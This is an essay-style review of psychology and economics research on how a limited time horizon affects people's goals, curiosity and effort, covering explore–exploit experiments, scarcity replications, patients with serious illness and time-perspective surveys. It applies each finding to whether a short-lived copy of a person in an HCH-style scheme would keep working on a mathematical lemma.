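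The player follows a simple rule of trying the unknown machine once, then staying with whichever machine looks better. The first try has an even chance of paying. If it pays, the estimated chance of winning on that machine rises to 2/3 and the player stays. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the player returns to the known machine. Each later try therefore yields an average of ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6, or about 0.633 points. Over *n* tries, exploring yields 0.5 + 0.633(*n* − 1) points on average, while staying with the known machine yields 0.6*n*.

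| Tries in total | Explore once, then commit | Stay with the known machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.20 | 6.00 |

Exploring loses an average of 0.1 points on the first try and gains an average of 1/30 of a point on each later one, so it breaks even at four tries and comes out ahead from five. If the rule also let the player go back to the known machine after a later failure, exploring would come out ahead at four tries but not at three.

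The calculation changes if other people can use the result. Suppose the player has only one try, but four others will each have one try afterwards and will know what happened. If the player explores, he loses 0.1 points and the others gain a total of 4/30, or about 0.13. The group does as well as a single player with five tries. But the others' tries affect the player's decision only if he cares about the others. A player who valued other people's points half as much as his own would need six later tries to break even instead of three. So a short future removes the reason to explore only if the player doesn't care about whoever will use the result. In HCH, that includes at least the copy above.

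Some evidence suggests that people treat what others have tried as shared experience. Winet's dissertation also includes four studies, conducted with Fishbach, Choshen-Hillel and Tu, in which 2,333 people chose between known and unknown options, such as cash bonuses. People chose the unknown option more often when they had learned about the known one from another person's experience than when the information came from a computer or an unidentified source. Winet and his co-authors propose that people spontaneously think of themselves and the other person as a group, which benefits from trying different things. However, the studies tested how people respond to discoveries others have already made, not whether they would give up points to make a discovery for somebody else.

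### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested whether people explore less when fewer choices remain. They used a computer game, the Horizon Task, which *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes in detail. Players choose between two slot machines whose payouts vary around different averages. These averages are fixed within a game but can change between games. The experimenters dictate the first four plays so that the player sees either two payouts from each machine, or three from one and one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six.

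*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that players with one choice left can't benefit from anything they learn. With six left, trying the less familiar machine early can improve later choices. Players explored more in the longer games. They chose the less familiar machine more often, which researchers call directed exploration, and their choices became more variable, which researchers call random exploration. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people use both to explore and can control them.

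This makes it harder to treat a loss of curiosity near an ending as evidence for socioemotional selectivity theory. The slot machines have no emotional meaning, and a player who reaches the last choice of one game usually has many more games to come. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* describes a version of the task with 128 test games that takes 30 to 45 minutes. People still adjust to the few choices left in the current game. Some of the shift to known restaurants and songs could have the same cause, because a new favourite is worth less to someone who can't soon return to it.

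The wish for a meaningful ending seems to influence people separately from the value of information. In the walk experiment, participants could not choose a route, and a walk unconnected with their lives still became less attractive when it was the last of the season. A person who thought only about gathering useful information would have no reason to react that way.

The two accounts also have different implications for a copy. Players with one choice left still try to win points, so they choose the machine that looks better. Similarly, a copy with little time might try to prove its lemma with a method it already knows instead of an unfamiliar one. This would change how it worked without reducing its engagement, and would often be sensible. It could become a problem if every copy in a tree did the same, because none would try an unusual approach that might have helped the others. Under the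 emotional account, the copy might stop caring about the lemma, which would be more serious.

### Few attempts and careful work

Having few attempts may even make people use each one more carefully. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated five experiments they had published in 2012, this time with roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each. In one, players fired a slingshot at targets in a video game. Some had three shots per level and 30 in total, while others had 15 per level and 150 in total.

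Players with few shots typically spent about 3.3 seconds aiming their first shot at each level, compared with about 2.5 seconds for players with many shots. Among players who could not borrow shots from later levels, those with few shots also scored more points per shot (2.42 against 1.91). Both differences replicated findings from 2012.

Whether scarcity sharpened their attention is less certain, because players with 150 shots may instead have grown bored and careless as the game went on. A difference on the first shot would count against this explanation. The 2012 experiment found one, but in the much larger replication it was small and statistically unreliable. Whatever the explanation, players with few shots took more care over them than players with many, which is the opposite of what one would expect if having few shots by itself made people give up.

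Scarcity also led people to borrow too much. In a trivia game, players had either 300 or 1,000 seconds, divided into rounds, and some could borrow time from later rounds. Those with less time borrowed 29% of their budget on average, while those with more borrowed 8%. Being able to borrow also hurt the scores of players with less time much more. Shah and colleagues think that these players concentrated on the question in front of them and neglected the rest of the game. The 300-second budget is shorter than the life of a 15-minute copy, so this is one of the few experiments on the right timescale. A copy has no later rounds to borrow from, but it could make a similar mistake by spending 14 minutes on one step of a proof and leaving too little time to write down the answer.

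Nine of the 13 original results replicated, but the failures also matter for a copy. In the 2012 paper, people given few guesses in a word game did worse on a later attention test than people given many, as though the extra concentration had tired them. In the replication, they did slightly better. The 2012 paper also reported that players who spent longer aiming in the slingshot game borrowed more shots, but the replication did not find this. So there is little evidence that concentrating under scarcity tires people, and the link between focus and neglect is uncertain.

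Later research on scarcity has an even poorer record. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit* (2021), students tried to replicate 20 randomly selected online studies that had cited the 2012 paper, and only four replications succeeded. The result about careful aiming is thus among the better supported in this literature. But it comes from a game that people could enjoy, and the players lost nothing important when their shots ran out.

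### Participation, enjoyment and control

Scarce time can also make people do more. Six weeks before graduation, psychologist Jaime Kurtz had final-year university students write about their college experiences every day for two weeks (Association for Psychological Science, *Making the Most of It*). Some wrote while thinking of graduation as very soon, and others while thinking of it as far off. Students who thought of graduation as close took part in more college-related activities and became happier over the course of the study, according to the abstract of Kurtz's 2008 paper, reposted in *A trick for appreciating the present moment* (Bownds, 2009).

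Both groups had the same six weeks left and the same opportunities, so the change came from how they thought about the time, as socioemotional selectivity theory would predict. The finding may not be very robust, though. In the dissertation on the same idea, *Looking to the future to Appreciate the Present*, Kurtz (2007) reports three studies and concedes that their results were "not entirely consistent".

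Students who felt that college was ending did more of what they would miss about it. Kurtz's examples are spending time with friends and taking scenic routes to class, neither of which is coursework. A copy of Hugh that reacted in the same way would put more effort into its lemma only if it would miss mathematics. Otherwise, it might spend its time remembering friends or looking out of the window.

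Whether an approaching end helps or spoils an experience may depend on how much control people have over it. Wei (2018), in *Essays on the Dynamics of Hedonic Experience*, a dissertation at the University of Alberta, reports five experiments on enjoyable experiences, including watching videos and sampling snacks. When people had a lot of control, knowing the end was near increased their enjoyment, apparently because it motivated them to make better use of the opportunity. When they had little control, it reduced their enjoyment, which Wei attributes to intrusive thoughts about the end that kept them from becoming fully absorbed.

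A copy would have some control, since it could decide how to approach its lemma and whether to pass parts of it on, but it could not choose the lemma or postpone its own end. Wei measured enjoyment of leisure, but people can work well on things they don't enjoy. Intrusive thoughts threaten a copy's work more directly, because a proof requires concentration and the end of a copy is harder to put out of mind than the end of a video.

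Wei also found that the harm did not depend on whether the end was pleasant, and that it disappeared when people saw the experience as a series of separate episodes. If this carried over to work, presenting the lemma as several short steps might protect a copy's concentration better than reassuring it about what happens afterwards.

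## People facing serious illness or a public threat

In the last set of experiments, people lost only small things, such as music or restaurants, and got them back afterwards. People with a life-threatening illness could lose everything, and many of them are far from old. If these younger patients set the same priorities as older people, age can't be the reason. But illness also brings pain, treatment and worried relatives, so studying patients doesn't isolate the effect of limited time as well as asking people to imagine moving across the country.

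### Men with HIV

In *Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others*, Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998) studied how people think about possible companions by having participants sort cards describing various people into groups. According to the summary in *Living With Limited Time* (Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015), participants imagined how they would feel in each person's company and grouped similar experiences. The groups show what a participant pays attention to. For example, someone who puts a sister with a close friend, and apart from a useful colleague, is probably going by affection, while someone who puts the friend with the colleague may be thinking about what both could teach him.

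In the first study, with people aged 18 to 88, older participants relied more on feelings when sorting items into groups. The second study gave the same task to young gay men of similar age, 37 on average, who were HIV-negative, HIV-positive without symptoms, or HIV-positive with symptoms. Feelings were more prominent in the men's sorting the closer they were to the end of life. According to Sullivan-Singh and colleagues, the men with symptoms gave feelings more weight than either of the other groups, much as older adults had.

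The card-sorting task has an advantage over the choice among three companions because people don't have to say whom they would rather see, and they can't easily guess which way of sorting the researchers hope for. But the task records how people think about others, and someone who sorts by affection may still spend their time on work.

The HIV-positive men without symptoms knew that they carried a potentially fatal virus, yet the men with symptoms differed from them. Perhaps death felt near only once symptoms appeared, just as the handover of Hong Kong affected young people's choices only when it was close. Or the symptoms may have mattered in themselves, since a sick man has good reason to care who will be kind to him. A copy of Hugh would be very close to its end but perfectly healthy, so the first explanation predicts a shift in its priorities and the second doesn't.

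### The goals of women with metastatic breast cancer

Sullivan-Singh and colleagues studied goals in general, so their research is closer to the copy's situation. They compared 113 women with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to distant organs or bones, with 50 women who had never had cancer. At the time, about 24% of women whose breast cancer had already spread at diagnosis survived for at least five years. The average age was 57 among the women with cancer and 53 among the others.

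Each woman listed up to 20 things she was trying to do in her everyday life. Two raters judged whether each goal involved enjoying the present, emotional satisfaction, close companions, planning for the future, gaining knowledge, or new and distant acquaintances. A goal could fit any number of these six categories, or none. The table gives the average share of a woman's goals that fit each category. The last column takes account of age and marital status.

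| What the goals involved | Women with cancer (%) | Women without cancer (%) | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the present | 78 | 61 | Yes |
| Emotional satisfaction | 76 | 62 | Yes |
| Close companions | 32 | 24 | No |
| Planning for the future | 32 | 42 | Yes |
| Gaining knowledge | 14 | 10 | No |
| New or distant acquaintances | 19 | 16 | No |

As the theory predicts, the balance of emotional satisfaction over knowledge was greater among women with cancer (F = 4.76, p = .031). The difference came entirely from emotional goals. Knowledge also took up a slightly larger share of the goals of women with cancer, though this could easily be chance.

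The illness itself may have kept the share of knowledge goals up. The raters coded "learn more about my disease and drugs" as a goal belonging to an open future, but a woman with cancer has a lot to learn, and much of it is useful within weeks. She might have lost interest in Spanish classes and become interested in clinical trials, and the totals would not show the change. Such a change would fit the theory quite well, because the theory concerns when a goal brings its benefits.

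The women with cancer also listed fewer goals, an average of 6.5 compared with 8.9. Multiplying these averages by the shares in the table gives a rough estimate of how many goals involved each aim. Women in both groups listed an average of about 0.9 goals that involved knowledge. Those with cancer listed about 5.0 that involved emotional satisfaction, compared with 5.5 for the others, and about 2.1 that involved planning for the future, compared with 3.7. By this estimate, plans for the future account for most of the gap in total goals, and the women with cancer had no more emotional goals than the others. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues suggest that the women were saving their resources for what mattered most to them, although tired women may also stop listing goals sooner.

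If a copy of Hugh trimmed its goals in the same way, it would drop most of Hugh's plans for next year, which it couldn't carry out anyway. Whether it kept the lemma as a goal would depend on how much Hugh cares about the project. Losing interest in distant plans could even help, since the copy would have fewer distractions.

The result for close companions is harder for the theory to explain. Carstensen's group has reported a preference for close company more often than any other effect, yet the two groups of women did not differ reliably in how strongly they favoured close over distant companions (p = .452). Goals about close companions were somewhat more common among women with cancer, and a larger study might have found a reliable difference. Still, a fatal illness apparently changed this preference less than imagining a move does.

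The raters also knew which women had cancer, because they had coded all of that group's goals before anyone recruited the women without cancer. One of the two raters was Sullivan-Singh herself, who knew the hypothesis. They agreed on more than 90% of their judgements, but they could have shared an expectation that affected how they interpreted some of the headings. For example, "Be a good role model for others" counted as a goal for someone with limited time, although children may benefit from a good role model for decades. Such an expectation would probably inflate the emotional categories, where the largest differences appeared.

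Finally, Sullivan-Singh and colleagues reasoned that women with metastatic cancer should see less time ahead of them, but reported no measure of how much time each woman thought she had. They acknowledged that the women probably varied in this, and that each further week of survival might feel like either a success or time running out.

### Time since diagnosis

Women who had lived with metastatic cancer for longer had a larger share of emotional goals. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated share of goals involving emotional satisfaction was 70% three months after the diagnosis of metastatic disease, 74% after 33 months and 79% after 63 months. The share involving knowledge barely changed, at 14%, 13% and 13%.

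The researchers asked about goals only once, so the pattern may not reflect a gradual change in each woman. Women who are alive five years after such a diagnosis are unusual and may always have had different priorities from those who die within two years. The researchers also tested whether four comparisons between kinds of goals varied with time since diagnosis, and only this one gave a reliable result.

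If the change is gradual, a copy with 15 minutes might end before its priorities had moved far. The evidence that it is gradual is mixed. Volunteers who imagine a shorter life change their answers within minutes, and in the cancer study even the women three months after diagnosis had a higher share of emotional goals than the women without cancer. People may quickly say what ought to matter to them now but take much longer to rearrange their lives around it, in which case a copy would have time only for the first.

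### Attention to faces

Sullivan-Singh and colleagues also looked for the positivity effect. On each trial of a computer task, a neutral face and an emotional face appeared side by side for one second, and then a dot appeared where one of them had been. Participants pressed a key to show which side the dot was on. People who are looking at a happy face should respond faster when the dot replaces it. Mather and Carstensen had found this pattern in older adults in 2003, along with a tendency to look away from sad and angry faces.

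Women with fatal cancer showed neither tendency. They were about four milliseconds slower when the dot replaced a happy face, which is the opposite of the predicted effect and well within chance. In a surprise memory test ten minutes later, both groups were better at recognising people they had first seen in a pair with a happy face, and cancer made no difference. Barber and colleagues, by contrast, found a positivity effect in students who only imagined having six months to live.

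Sullivan-Singh and colleagues offer several reasons. The women did the task after an interview about how cancer had affected their lives, which upset many of them. They also reported more symptoms of depression than the comparison group, and depression draws attention to unhappy faces. Living with cancer may use up the mental resources that the positivity effect requires. Or the effect may depend on some part of growing older that is unrelated to time left. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but all of them make it less likely that a short future automatically shifts a person's attention towards pleasant things. It is therefore a bit less plausible that a copy would neglect failed approaches to its lemma because they were unpleasant to think about.

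Eighty-six women with metastatic cancer, who knew their disease was fatal, carefully did a tedious task for somebody else as part of an assessment that paid $25. They made 120 key presses and then had 60 faces to recognise. Their average response times were between 512 and 517 milliseconds, compared with 508 to 513 for the other group, so they don't seem to have put in noticeably less effort. However, the researchers discarded the slowest 10% of responses in each group, which would have hidden some lapses of attention. A 90-minute session is also a small part of even six months, whereas a copy has to spend its whole life on the lemma.

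### Distress three months later

The same researchers contacted the women with cancer again after three months to see whether those with more goals about the present and about feelings, and fewer about the future, coped better. They had enough data to analyse 91 of the women. One of their measures was intrusive thoughts about cancer. Intrusive thoughts about its own end would interrupt a copy's work, as Wei suggests such thoughts do for people who have little control over an experience.

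Goals suited to a limited future predicted a fall in intrusive thoughts among the 31 unmarried women, but not among the 60 married ones. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues had not expected this difference, and speculate that unmarried women have to seek out support deliberately, which makes their goals matter more. Splitting a small sample often produces patterns that later studies fail to find, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper's abstract mentions the fall in intrusive thoughts but omits that it was limited to unmarried women.

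Goals suited to an open future predicted a decline in the benefits that women felt they had gained from having cancer, such as closer relationships or a greater appreciation of life, but did not predict more intrusive thoughts. A woman who keeps planning and learning may therefore miss some personal growth without becoming more distressed. Missing that growth would hardly matter for a copy that has 15 minutes to work on a lemma.

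### Newly diagnosed patients and the 2026 review

In a 2006 study, Pinquart and Silbereisen followed newly diagnosed cancer patients for six months. Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler (2026) summarise the results in *Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions*. Patients, especially young and middle-aged ones, preferred familiar and emotionally close companions more often than healthy people did. Over the six months, patients who thought their treatment was going well became more interested in widening their social circle.

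The second result resembles what happened when older people imagined the doctor's telephone call, except that these patients had received real news. Because the same people changed as their prospects improved, it is also less likely that cancer patients simply had stronger family ties to begin with. But successful treatment restores people's energy as well as extending their life expectancy, and patients may be more willing to meet strangers simply because they no longer feel sick.

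Ingwald and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of serious illness, mainly cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and concluded that the findings "consistently support" the theory. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence justifies. Six of the studies examined whether patients with more social support coped better or had better mental health. Social support also helps people of all ages who have plenty of time left, so these studies don't test whether a short future changes people's goals. Of the others, one is a theoretical paper with no data and another is an experiment on younger and older adults, not focused on patients. Ingwald and colleagues list only three studies under the hypothesis that patients have different priorities from healthy people, and they acknowledge that no study in the review directly tested whether perceived time explains the link between illness and goals.

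The review's account of the breast cancer research also differs from the original in ways that favour the theory:

- Ingwald and colleagues write that the women with cancer put more weight on emotional closeness. In the original, goals about close companions did not differ reliably between the groups.
- They write that the women's goals went with better psychological adjustment. In the original, this held for intrusive thoughts in unmarried women only, and goals suited to limited time did not predict a change in perceived benefits for anyone.
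- They describe the women as perceiving their future as limited, which Sullivan-Singh and colleagues assumed.
- They leave out the failure to find a positivity effect.

The review also gives conflicting descriptions of a study of Alzheimer's disease by Bohn and colleagues. According to the text, people with Alzheimer's preferred emotionally meaningful activities in a card-sorting task, but the table of studies describes a study of memory for positive material, in which time perspective made no difference to the effect. If the table is right, the result counts against the theory's explanation.

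Alzheimer's disease is poor evidence about time horizons. Ingwald and colleagues argue that the disease shortens a person's sense of the future by damaging memory and planning. Someone in that condition may live in the present because she can no longer think far ahead, rather than because she sees that her time is limited.

### What changes along with time

A fatal illness changes much more than a person's time horizon, which makes all the studies of patients hard to interpret. The women with metastatic cancer scored 55 on a measure of physical health, compared with 74 for the women without cancer. Pain and fatigue make a person want comfort. Treatment takes up time and makes it hard to plan a course or a trip. Relatives visit more often, and a patient may name them in her goals because she sees them more.

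Sullivan-Singh and colleagues checked for some of this. Among the women with cancer, physical health, the number of places the cancer had spread to and the stress of the illness were mostly unrelated to the kinds of goals they had. If feeling ill caused the shift, the sickest women should have shown it most. This result is helpful, but because all of these women had cancer, it can't show how having cancer at all affects someone's goals.

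The samples leave out people who might have answered differently. Of the 178 women researchers approached, 63 did not enrol, and most of those who declined said they were too ill or too busy. Some of the busy women may have been hurrying to finish a book or a project at work. They would be the people most like a copy that keeps working on its lemma, but nobody recorded their goals. The study also accepted only women who could walk and whose doctors expected them to live at least six months, so it missed women at the very end of life, whose remaining time is closest to a copy's.

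### Epidemics and attacks

A public threat can make healthy people think about death, so researchers can study the effect of those thoughts without the effects of pain and treatment. In a 2006 paper on the September 11 attacks and SARS, a severe lung infection that spread through Hong Kong in 2003, Helene Fung and Carstensen reported on whom people wanted to see. According to Sullivan-Singh and colleagues' summary of the SARS results, younger and older adults were equally likely to choose the close companion in the three-companion task at the height of the epidemic. Once the worst had passed, older adults again chose that person more often than younger adults did.

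Young people's preferences moved towards those of older people and then back, as they had around the Hong Kong handover six years earlier. Carstensen reports a similar shift after terrorist attacks, and Jiang and Carstensen also found smaller age differences than usual in questionnaires they used during COVID-19. The participants were not ill, so the effect does not require illness.

It is less clear that they felt they had little time left. SARS killed about 300 people in Hong Kong, out of a population of nearly seven million, and a healthy 25-year-old there could still expect to live for another half-century. The September 11 attacks had even less effect on the life expectancy of people who only watched them on television. The title of Fung and Carstensen's paper refers to life's fragility, but a person may feel that life could end at any moment and still expect it to last. Fear is again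 a possible explanation, and in an epidemic people may also avoid strangers because they could be infectious. The handover is better evidence on this point because it had a fixed date and carried no risk of infection.

Fung and Carstensen also asked some participants, during the epidemic and again afterwards, how distressed they were about SARS. Young people who had chosen the close companion during the epidemic showed a smaller fall in distress than other young people, even after the researchers controlled for initial distress. Older people showed the opposite trend, but it was not statistically reliable.

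Turning towards family may not calm young people as it calms the old, perhaps because they have had less practice at managing their feelings. Or some young people may have had a particular reason to worry, such as a grandmother with weak lungs, which made them choose a relative and kept them anxious after the others had relaxed. In either case, letting a young copy call home might not calm it enough to work on the lemma. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues doubt that the SARS result applies to cancer, since an epidemic brings a sudden and abstract fear of dying quickly, while their patients had a chronic disease and months or years to adjust to it. In this respect a copy is more like someone in an epidemic, except that its end is certain.

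### Huntington's disease and education

The evidence so far concerns what people say they want, but Huntington's disease lets researchers compare what people do over several years. A person with one parent who has this inherited brain disorder has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and most patients die within 10 to 20 years of the first problems with movement (Vazquez, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*).

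Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people with and without the Huntington's disease mutation who had faced the same risk of inheriting it. Carriers completed less education and less job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with roughly 10% less attendance. In an earlier working-paper version, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012) estimated the elasticity for completing college at 0.40. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes, but they leave considerable doubt about the size of the effect.

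This is the only research described so far in which people with shorter lives did less learning. The women with cancer had kept their goals about knowledge, but anything they were trying to do could count as a goal, and few of those goals can have taken as long or cost as much as a degree.

Economists have a simple explanation for the result that doesn't involve emotional goals. Suppose a course costs $60,000, including lost wages, and raises a person's earnings by $3,000 a year. The extra earnings cover the cost after 20 years. Someone who expects to work for 40 years gains $60,000, while someone who expects to work for 15 loses $15,000, even if both find the subject equally fascinating. As with the slot machines, this reason not to invest doesn't apply to a copy whose work benefits somebody else.

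People's beliefs about their future matter here, as they do in socioemotional selectivity theory. A carrier who has had no genetic test and no symptoms knows no more about his future than a brother without the mutation, so expectations can't explain any difference between them, such as the carrier leaving college earlier.

Vazquez and colleagues note that problems with thinking and mood can appear 10 to 20 years before problems with movement, which for many carriers means in their teens or twenties. A student may then drop out because studying has become harder. In their analysis of 14,392 people with an affected parent, those with the usual form of the mutation had 16% lower odds of finishing upper-secondary school than those without the mutation. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for where people lived and excluded those who had developed the disease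 before age 20. People with the longest form of the mutation, who tend to fall ill earliest, had 83% lower odds.

Growing up with a sick parent can disrupt schooling too. People whose parent's symptoms began at 45 or later had more than twice the odds of finishing upper-secondary school of those whose parent fell ill before 25. Oster and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing carriers with others who had faced the same risk, since both groups come from affected families. But they can't rule out the mutation's early effects on the carriers' brains. To the extent that those effects explain the gap in education, the gap is weak evidence about a copy, which would start work with Hugh's healthy brain.

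## Surveys of age, time perspective and curiosity

Surveys of the general population avoid most of the fear, pain or disruption that fatal illnesses and epidemics bring along with a shorter future. Researchers ask adults of all ages how much time they feel they have left, then check whether those who see less time ahead have the feelings and priorities the theory predicts. Surveys can't establish causes as experiments can, but they let researchers ask thousands of people about the futures they really expect.

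### The Future Time Perspective scale

Carstensen and Lang wrote the standard questionnaire, the Future Time Perspective scale, in 1996. Henry, Zacher and Desmette (2017) list its ten statements in *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*. People rate how much they agree with each. Agreeing with "Most of my life lies ahead of me" or "My future is filled with possibilities" counts towards seeing the future as open, while agreeing with "I have the sense time is running out" counts towards seeing it as limited. Many researchers combine the ratings into a single score.

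About half of the statements concern time, and the rest concern what a person can do with it. A healthy woman of 70 who has just retired may expect only 15 more years but have more freedom than ever. An unemployed man of 30 may expect 50 more years and see nothing good in them. The two could easily get the same score, although the theory makes opposite predictions about them.

In *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, Strough, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and colleagues (2016) studied how 3,933 Americans aged 18 to 93 viewed their future. A model with two separate dimensions, future opportunities and limited time, fitted the answers better than a model with one. Through middle age, people focused more on opportunities than on limits. From around 60, they focused more on limits, even after the researchers accounted for perceived health, retirement and how well people thought they made decisions.

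That is even later than the age of about 50 in the work Liao and Carstensen cite, and long after social networks narrow most steeply.

The survey also measured how much people dwelt on negative events. People did so more if they focused on their limited time and less if they focused on their opportunities. Older people dwelt on negative events less than younger people did, and this difference grew when the researchers controlled for how people saw their future, so a short future evidently wasn't the reason for it. This is mildly bad news for a copy of Hugh, because dwelling on its end would distract it from its lemma.

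### Limited futures and lower well-being

According to the theory, older people feel better partly because their time is short. People of any age who see a more limited future should therefore have better emotional well-being, other things being equal. But Grühn, Sharifian and Chu reported in 2016 that people who saw their future as more open had better well-being, and surveys by other groups found the same around that time.

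Soylu and Ozekes (2022) surveyed 478 Turkish adults aged 50 and over. Those who saw their future as more open were more satisfied with their social lives, scored higher on well-being, and had more close and distant contacts. The theory predicts that people who see their future as limited will drop distant contacts but keep close ones, so the finding that they had fewer close contacts conflicts with it.

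Roughly half of these people lived in nursing homes, though. Poor health can shorten someone's expected future, lower their mood and make it harder to see friends, which would produce all of these results even if time perspective had no effect. Soylu and Ozekes also didn't report what share of each person's contacts were close. That share can rise even when someone loses close contacts, which would still be a kind of selectivity. For example, going from ten close and thirty distant contacts to eight close and ten distant raises the share from 25% to 44%.

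The COVID-19 survey is harder to dismiss, partly because it came from Carstensen's own laboratory. *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being* (Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen, 2022) reports a survey of 1,101 Americans aged 18 to 98, including 156 residents of assisted living facilities, during the early months of the pandemic. Participants reported how often and how intensely they felt 16 positive and 13 negative emotions. Contrary to the researchers' hypotheses, people who saw their future as more limited had lower emotional well-being across ages.

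Older people in the COVID-19 survey still tended to feel better than younger ones, though their shorter time horizons seem to have reduced this advantage. The advantage grew when researchers compared only people who saw the same amount of time ahead, whereas it should have shrunk if short horizons explained it. As a hypothetical example, if 70-year-olds scored 0.2 points higher than 30-year-olds on a measure of well-being, the difference might rise to 0.3 among people with equal horizons.

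The pandemic was an unusual time for a survey, because a limited future may have meant dying alone in hospital to an 80-year-old in the spring of 2020. Shavit and colleagues suggest that limited time may be bad for people only under some conditions. But earlier surveys found the same pattern without a pandemic. A copy is also more like that 80-year-old than like a contented retiree, because its end is near and it has had no time to get used to the idea.

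Following the same people for years should help, since each person can be compared with their earlier self. Wirth, Wettstein and Rothermund (2024) report in *Longitudinal associations between time perspective and life satisfaction across adulthood* that earlier studies of this kind had not linked an increasingly limited future to higher well-being. One had linked it to lower well-being, but less strongly in old age, which gives the theory slight support.

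Their own study followed 459 Germans, who were 30 to 80 years old at the start and answered questionnaires in 2009, 2014 and 2019. How concrete people's futures were mattered most consistently. The researchers measured this with statements about having clear goals to pursue. People with more concrete futures were more satisfied with their lives, and the same person was more satisfied at times when the future seemed more concrete. A copy with 15 minutes and one lemma to work on has an extremely short but very concrete future, so it might be less unhappy than its time limit suggests, although nobody in the study had a future like that.

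*Thinking About Time Influences Emotional Experience Differently in Older and Younger Adults* (Chen, Growney and Carstensen, 2023) surveyed 190 adults five times a day for a week. People felt better when they were thinking about the present and worse when they were thinking about the past, as one might expect from the theory. But older people were no more likely than younger ones to be thinking about the present. If a shorter future turns people's attention to the present, this survey should have been a good way to detect it.

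### The value of remaining time

Carstensen's group has offered two explanations for the disappointing survey results. The first is that the Future Time Perspective scale partly measures optimism. Optimistic people see more possibilities ahead and also tend to be happier and healthier, so seeing the future as open would correlate with well-being even if a sense of limited time were good for people.

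This explanation is plausible, but the hourglass study suggests it is incomplete. If optimism about opportunities were the whole problem, results for the separate dimension of limited time should have matched the theory's prediction, but people who focused on limited time dwelt more on negative events. A defender of the theory could reply that gloomy people readily agree that time is running out, however many years they have left. That may be right, but if mood affects the answers so much, researchers should be equally cautious about surveys using this scale that have supported the theory.

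The optimism explanation also gives little reason to expect a copy to be happier than other people with limited futures. Even if those people are unhappy only because they lack opportunities, a copy lacks opportunities too.

The second explanation is that the scale measures how long the future seems but not how much people value it. On this view, people savour what they have and stop worrying about trivial things because time becomes more precious as it runs short. Someone who notices that little time remains, but doesn't value it more, may not change in these ways.

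The group therefore developed a new measure. In *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring*, Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022) gave an early version, the time savoring scale, to 1,384 adults. Older people scored higher (r = .23), with age accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores. Time savoring also statistically explained part of older people's greater happiness and life satisfaction. *What's time got to do with it?* introduced the Appreciation of Remaining Time scale in 2024. A person's score is the average of their answers, and higher scores mean a greater tendency to appreciate the time that remains (Carstensen, Chu and colleagues, 2024, *The Appreciation of Remaining Time (ART) Scale*).

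Growney, Matteson and Carstensen (2025) tested the scale on 406 people aged 18 to 90 in *Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood*. The results all fit the theory. Older participants reported greater appreciation of time, which was associated with better emotional well-being and a stronger preference for emotionally meaningful companions. Appreciation of time was also statistically distinct from gratitude, savouring in general and existing measures of time perspective.

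### Whether the new scale rescues the theory

Replacing a bad instrument is normal in science, and appreciation was part of this research well before the new scale existed. Reed, Chan and Mikels (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, described people's priorities as changing when they "increasingly appreciate the fragility of life". The students whom Kurtz led to think of graduation as near also reported more appreciation for college life.

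The timing of the new scale is still a reason for caution. Carstensen's group built it after the old one had repeatedly produced results that contradicted the theory, and the change makes some failures easier to dismiss. If a future study finds that people with little time left are miserable, a defender can now say that these people noticed the shortage but didn't come to appreciate the time that remained. The theory would then predict better well-being only in people who respond to limited time by treasuring it, which is fairly obvious without the theory.

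For a similar reason, the link between appreciation and well-being is weak evidence. Treasuring one's remaining time is pleasant, and someone who is already happy has more to treasure. The scale is distinct from gratitude, but both could still depend on mood. Growney and colleagues also questioned participants only once, so they couldn't tell whether appreciation made people happier or happiness made them more appreciative.

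Their result about companions is more useful because choosing a sister over a stranger isn't itself a happy feeling, so mood can't explain it as directly. The choice could still reflect good family relationships, which would give a person more reason both to value the coming years and to spend them with relatives.

An independent test would need researchers who have no stake in the theory and who state in advance which results would count against it. Like Kurtz, they could randomly assign people to see the same ending as near or far, and they could then measure appreciation first. The revised theory would be in doubt if the near ending failed to raise appreciation, or raised it without changing what people did afterward. The main outcome should be a behavior, such as how people spend a free afternoon, because questionnaires about well-being are open to the problem with mood. It would also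 help to include endings that people don't mind. Kurtz's students all liked college a great deal, so the study can't show whether a near ending makes people appreciate something they find dull.

The revision makes the theory's prediction about the copy less definite. A copy that knew it had 15 minutes would meet the old condition, a short perceived future, but might not meet the new one, appreciating the time it has left. If it panicked or felt cheated, it wouldn't be appreciating that time, and the revised theory gives little basis for predicting what it would do. If it did come to treasure those minutes, it might decide that a lemma was trivial and drop it.

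### Motives and effort at work

Whether a copy works matters more than its happiness. Henry and colleagues reviewed 33 articles that used the Future Time Perspective scale or a version about careers, and some of the articles measured motivation directly.

In a study that surveyed 660 university employees twice, people who saw their future as more open had stronger motives to develop themselves, and those who saw it as more limited had weaker ones. Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts this pattern for knowledge-related goals. People who saw their future as more limited also had stronger generativity motives, meaning they cared more about helping and guiding others, especially younger people.

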